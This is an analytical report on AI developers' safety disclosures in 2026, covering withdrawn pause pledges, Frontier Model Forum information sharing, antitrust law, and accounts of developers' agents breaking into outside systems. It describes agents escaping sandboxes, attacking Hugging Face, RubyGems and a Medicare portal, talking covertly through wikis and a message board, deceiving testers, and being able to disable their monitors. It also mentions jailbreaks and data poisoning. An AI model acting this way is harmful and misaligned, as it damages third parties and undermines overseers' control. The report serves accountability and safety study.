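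The main argument for dropping the pledge is that a careful developer that stops alone leaves the race to less careful ones. The argument holds in the following invented example. Suppose developers A and B are equally likely to win, and A's system has an 80% chance of being safe and B's has a 60% chance. The chance of a safe outcome is then 70%. If A pauses, its system's chance of being safe rises to 95%, but its chance of winning falls to 10%. The chance of a safe outcome falls to 63.5%, so pausing is the more dangerous choice even for someone who doesn't care which company wins.

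That result assumes that B carries on as before. If A's pause raised B's safety above about 0.67, either by shaming B into more caution or by leading a government to step in, pausing would be the safer choice. Supporters and critics of Anthropic's change therefore disagree mainly about whether one company's restraint influences the others. The simulated races slightly support the critics, because participants tended to copy a rival's last move. But the participants were playing for £2, and a real company that paused would risk much more before finding out whether anyone followed.

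One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute wants the company to reverse it. Reviewers also found that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had weakened its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable. In comments published by the Future of Life Institute, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, accused companies of planning to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. OpenAI's text does not go that far, because it still promises not to add meaningfully to the risk.

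None of these clauses lets a company stop publishing. Anthropic's revision added things to publish, including risk reports and a roadmap of planned safety work, and the institute's reviewers credited the company for having outsiders review the risk reports. The company withdrew a promise to act while extending its promises to disclose, which is what one would expect under race pressure. A developer that pauses could lose the race, while publishing a report takes some staff time and perhaps causes some embarrassment.

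The trade may make the reports more honest. Under the old pledge, a company had to stop work if it found its model too dangerous for its safeguards, which gave it a reason to read ambiguous test results favourably. That reason is now weaker. But if a risk report shows that a model is dangerous, readers can no longer cite a promise by the company to act.

By June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all of this support is conditional on several well-resourced companies in several countries stopping at the same time, on terms that everyone can verify, and no company has offered to stop first.

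### Is race pressure the cause?

There is evidence that AI developers disclosed more in 2026. Anthropic publishes the standing instructions it gives its models and a description of how it wants them to behave. In April it published an assessment of Mythos, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Reviewers praised Alibaba for being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. OpenAI regularly reports on people who misuse its systems.

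Longer reports do not always contain more useful information, though. The assessment of Mythos warned the public about a serious danger, but it also advertised what Anthropic could build. Almost no company had its safety evaluations independently reviewed, and the institute admits that it has to assume official reports are truthful. One reviewer complained that companies presented their products as safer than the alternatives when the products differed only marginally on the largest risks.

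Legal requirements may also explain the growth in reporting. Developers published fuller safety frameworks as deadlines under American state laws and European rules approached, and a framework written to satisfy a regulator is weak evidence of what a company would disclose by choice. A rise in reporting after those laws take effect therefore cannot show that developers still disclose voluntarily when they believe they are in a race.

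Causes other than the race could also explain the losses. Legal risk probably explains much of the silence about training data. Limited staff time and indifference matter too. One company that declined to take part in the 2025 Transparency Index said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. A third said this kind of transparency did not suit a company that sells to businesses, although the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell mainly to businesses.

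Those three companies averaged 78 points, while a group of seven that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta averaged 36. The gap might exist because companies outside the race to build the most powerful AI find it easier to be open, though Midjourney, which makes images and is hardly in that race, scored 14, the same as xAI. Another possible reason is that business customers may ask more questions than consumers do. The Index attributes the differences mostly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, since companies facing similar conditions disclose very different amounts.

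The case that race pressure influences companies is strongest where they mention rivals, as OpenAI does in its clause on safeguards and Anthropic does in its condition for pausing. It is fairly strong for secrecy about computing power, which the leading developers have obvious competitive reasons to hide, and for Google's late model card. It is weak for safety reports in general. If the race were the main influence on these reports, the companies closest to winning should have cut back the most, but in 2026 they were still publishing far more about safety than xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral.

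## What do AI developers tell each other in private, and does competition law stand in the way?

Developers also share information they never publish. Since March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) have exchanged warnings under a private agreement, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. Some people in the industry argue that competition law, which bans certain agreements between rivals, prevents developers from sharing more. Most current and former American officials who have commented think the law already lets companies cooperate on safety.

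### The Forum's agreement

The FMF's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All its members signed the agreement, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, after their experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out what they could share. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* dates the announcement to 28 March 2025. The agreement covers three categories:

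- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data.
- Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. Members can share who is behind an attempt and how it works.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as hacking, helping to make weapons or acting autonomously.

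The Frontier Model Forum explained in May 2026 that a member may use the information it receives only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, it may use a rival's jailbreaks to test its own model or strengthen that model's defences, but not to make the model more attractive to customers. The contract formally limits spillover into commercial work, but staff can't forget what they have learned about a rival's model.

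The FMF describes the exchange as secure and confidential, with protection for intellectual property. In its published accounts, it doesn't explain how a company submits a warning, whether every member receives it or how quickly it arrives. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also found very few public details about the process.

None of the published categories is specifically for accidents. If a model broke out of a test, its developer could report the weakness that let it out or the hacking ability it showed, without describing the accident itself. This gap is surprising because the FMF argues that voluntary sharing is generally better for near misses that are too minor for a formal report. The agreement also leaves out developers outside the FMF, including xAI and DeepSeek.

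In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information in all three categories in the first year, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The FMF had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from a scientist or from someone planning an attack. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the FMF, starting with other leading AI developers, and to set up more channels with governments.

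The update contains no numbers, so outsiders can't tell whether the members shared a few jailbreaks a year or thousands. They also can't tell which members contribute, or whether any member has disclosed a failure of its own that the others would not otherwise have discovered. The FMF says the sharing led to concrete safety improvements but gives no example that anyone could check.

Confidentiality doesn't fully explain the lack of numbers. NASA publishes how many reports it receives from pilots each month and how many alerts it issues, without identifying anyone. The FMF could publish a yearly total for each category without revealing who sent what. A separate count of reports about members' own failures would be even more informative, since a company has little to lose by passing on a warning about criminals.

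### Helping rivals against another rival

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the FMF to share information about Chinese companies copying their models through distillation. In distillation, a company sends a strong model a large number of questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. Developers often do this with their own models, but the three American companies forbid competitors from doing it to theirs. They hoped to detect the copying, identify who was responsible and block it, according to the Bloomberg article, which the Hindustan Times carried as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment.

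The companies have a safety reason to stop the copying, because a copied model may lack the safeguards that keep the original from helping someone make a pathogen. They also have a commercial reason, since American officials estimate that copying costs US developers billions of dollars a year in lost profit, according to an unnamed person familiar with the estimate. Both reasons are hard to weigh because the three companies have not shown how much Chinese developers' progress depends on copying.

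Having a common opponent explains this exchange at least as well as concern for safety does. The earlier calculation of whether to disclose included only two developers, but here there is a third. If a Chinese company copies Google's model and sells the copy cheaply, OpenAI loses customers too. So OpenAI gains by helping Google stop the copying, even if it doesn't care whether Google's models are safe and would hate to see Google win.

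The FMF has so far limited its exchange of warnings to members, which also fits this explanation. DeepSeek, which is not a member, would have safer models if it knew about the jailbreaks that members exchange, and a disaster caused by one of its models could hurt people anywhere. But the FMF may have other reasons for excluding outsiders, such as the risk that they would misuse the jailbreaks, so this is only weak evidence about motives.

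Alliances of this kind can also form against other American companies. Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* that the two companies lobbied together to make sure lagging competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, would have to follow the same federal rules. Meta is a member of the FMF, as are OpenAI and Anthropic. Two developers that cooperate against a third may share little with each other once the third is no longer a threat, so their cooperation doesn't show that they would share safety information if they were racing each other.

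### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic revealed more about themselves in the summer of 2025, when each tested the other's models. According to Dataconomy, each gave the other access to versions with some safeguards reduced. This let testers see more of how the models themselves behaved. *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested several OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anthropic looked for behaviours including flattery, whistleblowing, attempts at self-preservation and willingness to help people do harm, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

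Both companies published their results in late August. According to Mint, Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken a rule, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with requests that could cause real harm. iAfrica also describes striking differences between the models in tests of refusals and made-up answers.

Each company let a competitor publish bad news about it, which the FMF's exchanges don't require. But the models were already on sale, so customers and outside researchers could have found many of the same faults. Felstead considers the use of released models a possible weakness, because tests of unreleased models could reveal a danger before the public faces it.

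The two companies later discussed formalizing the arrangement in a legally binding agreement, according to Mint's account of a September 2026 report in The Information, a technology news site. Each would have tested the other's commercial models and promised not to keep the data. That promise would have made copying by distillation harder, since distillation requires the tester's questions and the model's answers. The agreement would not have covered unreleased models.

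It is unclear what happened to the agreement. Mint describes the negotiations as continuing, but The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* places the idea in the "recent past", before that summer's security incidents. Ehsan (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. This is weak evidence, because Ehsan writes for an investment site and relied on a podcast's summary, but it fits The Information's headline better than Mint's version does. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI announced testing agreements with four outside organisations, none of them a rival developer.

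Ehsan suggests two reasons a company might back out. First, a rival that tests the company's model learns where it fails. This hurts the company immediately, while the safety benefit is spread among everyone. Second, the tests create a written record. If a rival warns that a model is dangerous and the company releases it anyway, people harmed by the model could use the warning in court. Nobody has shown that either concern ended the negotiations. But the legal risk exists in any arrangement in which rivals put warnings in writing, and a company can avoid it by never asking to be tested.

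At a conference in September 2026, Musk proposed a broader scheme in which the leading American developers and three or four Chinese ones would test one another's models before release. He acknowledged that his competitors had not agreed, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*.

### What competition law forbids

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Some agreements between competitors are illegal whatever the reason for them (illegal *per se*), including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state governments and private plaintiffs can all sue, and private plaintiffs can generally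 recover three times their losses.

The table roughly ranks the risks, based on Felstead's analysis and a lawyers' guide published by Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles.

| What developers exchange or agree | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, signs of an attack, defensive methods | Low |
| Accident reports, results of testing each other's released models | Low, depending on the details |
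| Access to unreleased models | Moderate, because a rival could infer business plans |
| Release dates, prices, spending on training | High |
| An agreement to slow down or pause | Highest, and possibly illegal *per se* |

Competition law interferes least when developers share safety knowledge and accident reports, and most when they share how far along they are or when they plan to release. Developers usually have little desire to tell rivals their release dates anyway. But two developers that wanted to slow down together would each need to know how far the other had got, and the law makes it risky to share that information.

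A developer that publishes such information on its own initiative is legally safer, because Section 1 applies to agreements and a company acting alone hasn't made one. OpenAI and Anthropic probably took much less legal risk by publishing figures on automated research in September 2026 than they would have by trading the same figures in private.

The distinction between acting alone and agreeing also affects what developers can do after a warning. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities and notifies the others, which then pause similar work. The companies face little legal risk if each decides for itself whether to pause, but a court could treat a contract to pause as a limit on output. An independent auditor and objective tests would give them a better defence, though one company's failed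 test would still stop another's work. They would be legally safe if a law required them to pause.

OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with another project and assist it raises the same problem. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing. But assisting the other project would probably require that project's consent, and Felstead thinks the resulting agreement could break the law.

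A safety motive may not help developers much in court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this case may prevent courts from accepting improved safety as an excuse for harm to competition. Developers would have a stronger defence if they could show that sharing safety information also led to better products.

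The closest official guidance is an April 2014 policy statement from the Justice Department and the FTC on companies sharing information about cyber threats. The agencies thought that well-designed sharing of technical information, such as the signs of an attack and the measures that stop it, was unlikely to harm competition. The statement doesn't cover prices, output, costs or business plans. It is a good model for sharing jailbreaks, which resemble software flaws, but it doesn't assure developers that they can discuss the pace of AI development or the timing of releases.

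### Who wants the law changed?

Felstead concedes that most safety cooperation, including sharing accident reports and testing each other's models, would probably survive a legal challenge. He still argues for reform because companies under commercial pressure may not want to risk a challenge. An investigation is expensive even for a company that wins. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to clarify what the law allows.

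Uncertainty increased in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors. Those guidelines had protected some small collaborations, such as those whose partners held no more than 20% of a market, but that protection would hardly help the leading AI developers. Felstead suggests new guidelines with a safe harbour, a rule that would protect safety research from penalties.

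Congress could give stronger protection. Felstead favours an exemption for sharing information about the risks of advanced models, similar to the one Congress passed for cyber threats in 2015. He also suggests amending a law on joint research. Under that law, courts must apply the rule of reason, and companies that register a project can limit the damages they might owe. The law doesn't protect limits on output, so he would add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and remain open to review.

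Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised the issue again on 12 September 2026 in an essay calling on developers to slow down together. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, he wrote that some of the coordination he wanted was "legally challenging" and would need government support, such as mediation or an antitrust waiver. Three days later, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver (*OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, Claims Journal, 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg).

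The two companies may disagree less than this suggests. Amodei's proposal included possible limits on computing power and on using AI to improve AI, which resemble limits on output much more than sharing safety findings does. Lehane was defending cooperation on safety, and might have answered differently if asked about a joint limit on training.

Four current and former officials were sceptical of an exemption:

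- FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He suspected that large developers wanted both in order to keep smaller competitors out.
- Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous products and contain no exemption for AI.
- Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought the law could accommodate cooperation on safety. He said that any leading developer with a concern "would get a meeting".
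- Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the same division, said that companies need no exemption for legitimate safety work because the law doesn't prohibit it. He also denied that they need to coordinate to make safe products.

Koenig (2026) reports in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* that FTC Chair Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The suspicion is easier to understand because the requests became broader. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver, but by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a joint slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

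Slowing down together does carry legal risk, however. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that plaintiffs have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

### Where the law stood in December 2026

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption from competition law that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. By mid-September the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, according to one unnamed person quoted by Bloomberg. It is unclear whether it was still in the bill in December. The Chamber of Commerce's experts were still debating in mid-November whether an exemption was needed, so the proposal had probably not become law by then.

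The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the Justice Department and the FTC were also rewriting their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. In September the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety in particular, but it does not appear to have issued any by early December. The guidance it announced on 3 December instead covers how prosecutors should judge the compliance programmes of companies that build or use AI, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026).

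In a White House accord published on 29 September, six companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, suggests the accord might work as the waiver Amodei wanted. It would be hard for the government to prosecute companies for holding meetings the president had endorsed. But the accord is voluntary and doesn't change the Sherman Act, so it can't stop a private plaintiff from suing.

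### An obstacle or an excuse?

Competition law is a serious obstacle to an agreement on pace, but only a small one to sharing warnings and accident reports. It could still stop some warnings. In the earlier calculation, a warning about outside attackers was worth only 0.001 to a developer with an enmity of 0.9, so a legal burden of 0.002 would be enough to prevent it. Clear guidance could remove that burden, but it would not make the same developer willing to share a research method with high spillover.

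The exchange on model copying is the best evidence that legal uncertainty holds companies back from sharing. People familiar with it told Bloomberg that companies were sharing less than they might because they were unsure what the law allowed. The companies stood to gain money by stopping the copying, so they had little reason to invent an excuse for sharing less. But they had a reason to exaggerate, because they also wanted the government to give them more freedom to cooperate.

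Competition law is a much less convincing explanation for a failure to share accident reports. Felstead and the lawyers on Mondaq both consider such reports among the safer things to exchange, and the government has encouraged developers to share information about threats. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025, after the agencies had withdrawn their guidelines. If the later agreement collapsed, something other than competition law probably contributed.

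Developers could test whether competition law stops them from sharing by asking the Justice Department for a business review. A company describes a planned arrangement, and the department says whether it would challenge the plan. Several of the Chamber of Commerce's experts recommended this. If developers got approval to exchange accident reports and still didn't share them, they could no longer blame competition law.

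## How did developers disclose their own agents' break-ins in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, several developers' AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) broke into the systems of outside organisations during training and tests. Competition law does little to stop developers from reporting such serious accidents, but none of the companies' White House commitments required them to do so. How they handled the break-ins is therefore some of the best evidence on voluntary disclosure. In most of the known cases, the public first heard from someone other than the developer, such as the victim or a journalist.

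### Who told whom, and when

The table covers five cases and gives a lag as a range when the exact day is unclear. Anthropic's first lag starts from the earliest of its three break-ins.

| Case | Break-in | Developer found out | Developer told victim | Developer's public statement | Days from break-in to statement | Days from discovery to statement | Who told the public first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
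| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 | 1 | Hugging Face, 16 July |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July (one not reached by 30 July) | 30 July | 91–120 | 6 | Anthropic |
| Meta: one company | Unclear | Late July | Unclear | 5 August | Unclear | About 5–9 | The Information |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July | Date unclear | 18 September | 110–140 | About 49–53 | Wall Street Journal |
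| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | 10 September | By 6 October | At most 110 | Unclear | Unclear |

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement but did not yet know whose model was responsible (Hugging Face (2026), in *Security incident disclosure*). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day, apparently to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to discover that agents had broken into its own internal systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen access keys that OpenAI's investigators had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI realised that the attacker was its own model. The programmer Simon Willison reconstructed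 this sequence from OpenAI's talk at a security conference (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and it credited Hugging Face with detecting the attack on Hugging Face's own systems. It did not mention that it had connected the activity to the attack only by talking to Hugging Face. The statement was prompt and probably accurate, but it made OpenAI's monitoring look better than it was.

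Two days later Anthropic began checking its own records, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into a total of three real organisations. Irregular, an outside testing firm, had run those tests on computers that should have been cut off from the internet but were not. Anthropic told Irregular and the victims on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

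Irregular told every affected developer about the problem in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Anthropic wrote that neither it nor Irregular had known about the open connection before Anthropic's review, so the review probably prompted the warnings to Meta and Google. The table therefore gives an assumed date of between 27 and 31 July for those warnings.

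Meta confirmed its model's break-in on 5 August, after Mann had reported it from unnamed sources in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Fortune (2026) credits The Information, which published Mann's article, with breaking the story. Meta admitted that its model had exploited a security flaw in another company's service and blamed a mistake by Irregular, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Mann's sources also said that the model had changed the victim's internal systems. Huo (2026) called Meta's statement very brief and vague in the public radio report *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*.

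Google said nothing publicly for about seven weeks after Irregular's warning, then confirmed its case on 18 September, following a Wall Street Journal report. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google said it had made sure the three companies knew and saw no need for a public statement because its model had done them no damage. Google also notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google's reasoning has some merit, since the people who most needed the warning got it. But its silence kept the public from learning that a fourth leading developer's models had done the same thing, which matters for judging whether the problem lies with one careless company or the whole industry.

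After Irregular's mistake, several developers learned of the same kind of failure at about the same time, which makes their disclosures unusually fair to compare. *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI described its Irregular case in a post on 5 August. Meta confirmed its case the same day, once a journalist had the story, and Google waited another 44 days. The three faced similar technical and legal questions, so the differences in disclosure probably came from their own choices.

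Between 25 and 28 July, agents that Britain's AI Security Institute was testing tried to trick real people into accepting malicious code. Willison notes that the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access. The institute found 19 cases of unsanctioned activity in 122 test attempts and had published a technical paper by 5 August, at most 11 days after the first case. It sells no models, so it had less to lose by publishing than a developer would. But its speed suggests that a detailed account takes days rather than months to prepare.

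The Australian case is the hardest to judge. OpenAI's agents reportedly accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, on 18 June, and OpenAI told the government 84 days later. The delay was a failure of monitoring if OpenAI had only just found out, but a failure of disclosure if it had known for weeks. By 6 October, an OpenAI executive was explaining to the Australian parliament what monitoring the company had added since.

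### What OpenAI published in August

On 26 August OpenAI released a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face attack, together with a shorter account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They disclose that in late May an internal team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board, where agents shared information, and had seen agents reaching the internet when they should not have. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report showed that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

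OpenAI also admitted that it had not run its usual monitoring of agents' reasoning on these tests. It estimated that the current version of that monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI adds in the technical report that the safeguards it uses for customers would have classified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI would have left these findings out if it had wanted only to protect itself.

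The observations in late May were of a near miss, and OpenAI disclosed them about three months later. The first obstacle was that the warning did not reach the people inside the company who needed it. NASA's reporting system lets pilots avoid this problem by reporting directly to an outside body, but OpenAI's staff had no equivalent system for warning other developers.

OpenAI was much quicker to report a technical flaw. By 8 July it had told JFrog about one of the weaknesses the agents had exploited in JFrog's software. This was before the attack on Hugging Face and two weeks before OpenAI told the public anything. JFrog could fix the flaw, and OpenAI had little to lose by reporting it. The contrast fits the earlier calculation, in which embarrassment and legal risk make an accident report harder to share than a technical fix.

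Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day. OpenAI had requested the analysis but limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The limit is defensible because that period covers the attack on Hugging Face. But it excludes the warning signs in May, the access to the Medicare portal in June and most of the agents' later attack on OpenAI's internal network, so outsiders depended on OpenAI's own account of those events.

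Anthropic said it was discussing broader terms for its own outside review, which would let METR read every transcript and run its own prompts on the models involved. But about a month after its disclosure, the company still said it was planning the review.

### What outsiders found in September and October

OpenAI's reports did not cover everything its agents had done. Around early September, four outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had exchanged thousands of messages by editing public wikis. About a week later, three of them reported that in May OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software. OpenAI had not disclosed that attack, according to Willison's log.

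The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites, but only because of reports about other websites. It found unauthorised edits by OpenAI's agents, unsuccessful attempts to exploit a note-taking tool and hundreds of thousands of data queries. The edits appear to have started on 12 May, almost five months before the announcement.

Anthropic's later disclosures were also incomplete. It reported a fourth break-in in September, after one of its researchers had resigned over safety concerns. On 9 October it described further activity by its agents without naming the websites involved. The New York Times learned from two sources that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department website. Anthropic's omission hid its agents' use of a government website, though a company may have good reasons not to name a victim.

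### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models without enough monitoring. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that his press release gives the figure as "at least 80". No court has ruled on these claims.

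NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that the figure is larger than the number of cases OpenAI had made public or outside researchers had found. On 28 July OpenAI had described "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed passwords or keys to get into accounts on other services. In September it published six cases of misbehaviour and called them an initial set. These numbers may measure different things, since an agent could escape a test without breaking into anyone's account, and a single loss of control could involve hundreds of agents. But even on a generous reading, there is a large gap between what OpenAI told the state and what it told the public.

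Bonta draws heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures. His claim that the company ignored or missed signs of trouble before the attack closely matches what OpenAI published on 26 August. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also cites an October OpenAI report that found agents inside the company could disable the systems monitoring them, and a November report that found more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI had no obvious legal duty to publish research like this, and the research is now evidence against it.

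The lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI disclosed too little. Bonta sent the company a subpoena in September, and his office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The California Attorney General says OpenAI sent mostly public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works, pay penalties and give up profits from the practices at issue.

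OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has found. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand its models' misbehaviour, including by publishing technical and independent reports. He said it had dealt constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. OpenAI and the state disagree about whether the company has been open partly because they have different audiences in mind, and a company can publish a long report for everyone while refusing to answer a prosecutor's specific questions.

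### Why did the companies disclose?

One admission may have made the next one easier. The second company to disclose can point out that its rival had the same problem, so it should face less criticism than the first. If so, other disclosures should have followed soon after OpenAI's, with the mildest cases among the earliest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did all make statements within 16 days. Anthropic also compared its case with OpenAI's. It praised OpenAI for publishing, then explained that OpenAI's models had broken out through an unknown flaw, while Anthropic's had used a connection left open by mistake. Meta described its case as similar to earlier ones.

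Google's silence is hard to reconcile with this explanation. By early August three rivals had already admitted to break-ins, and Google could have said in its own admission that its model stopped each time it recognised a real company. Such an admission would have done Google little harm, but the company did not make one until the Wall Street Journal had the story.

OpenAI's admission probably mattered more because it prompted others to check for similar break-ins. In June, Anthropic could not have disclosed its own break-ins because it did not know about them. It began looking two days after OpenAI's statement, and its review appears to have led Irregular to warn the other developers. One public accident report therefore helped uncover break-ins at several companies within about ten days. Rivals gained this safety knowledge without any private agreement, and its usefulness did not depend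 on their goodwill toward OpenAI.

Another explanation is that outsiders forced companies to disclose. If so, we would expect companies to speak only when somebody else already has the story or is about to get it. This fits Meta and Google best. It also fits OpenAI's first admission fairly well. Hugging Face had announced the attack, called in law enforcement and begun tracing what happened, so OpenAI might not have been able to hide its role for long. OpenAI's disclosure of six cases in September also came soon after outside researchers had published the wiki messages.

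Pressure from outsiders does not explain Anthropic's disclosure in July. Neither of the victims it reached had noticed anything, and no journalist is known to have been asking. Anthropic told Irregular and the victims before it told the public, so by 30 July enough people knew for a leak to be likely. But Anthropic had created that risk itself by looking for break-ins and then warning the victims. Outside pressure also cannot easily explain why OpenAI published so much detail about the warning signs in May.

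The companies may instead have been preparing for legal duties. On the day of OpenAI's admission, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing advanced models and reporting incidents, and two days later two House members proposed requiring developers to be able to shut down their models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If these proposals drove disclosure, companies facing the same future rules should have behaved alike and timed their statements to legal deadlines.

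The proposed rules do not explain why Anthropic disclosed, because Google faced the same proposals and kept quiet. The incident reporting system in Warner's bill would have been voluntary, and existing reporting laws have gaps. The dates also rule out some legal demands as the cause. State attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence in early August, but OpenAI had already said on 29 July that it was working on a technical report. Alabama's subpoena came on 24 August, too late to have prompted a report that appeared two days later.

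Fear of liability could still have affected what companies said. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). That made bad news more damaging, but it also made hiding it from future investors riskier. Fear of liability may be part of why OpenAI published a long report, though no public evidence shows that it was.

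Pressure from outsiders explains more cases than any other explanation, but Anthropic's disclosure shows that a developer will sometimes report an embarrassing accident without being caught. This is encouraging, though it is only one disclosure, by a company that markets itself as unusually careful. Anthropic may also have benefited from disclosing after OpenAI, because its account made its failures look milder than OpenAI's.

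### Was candour punished?

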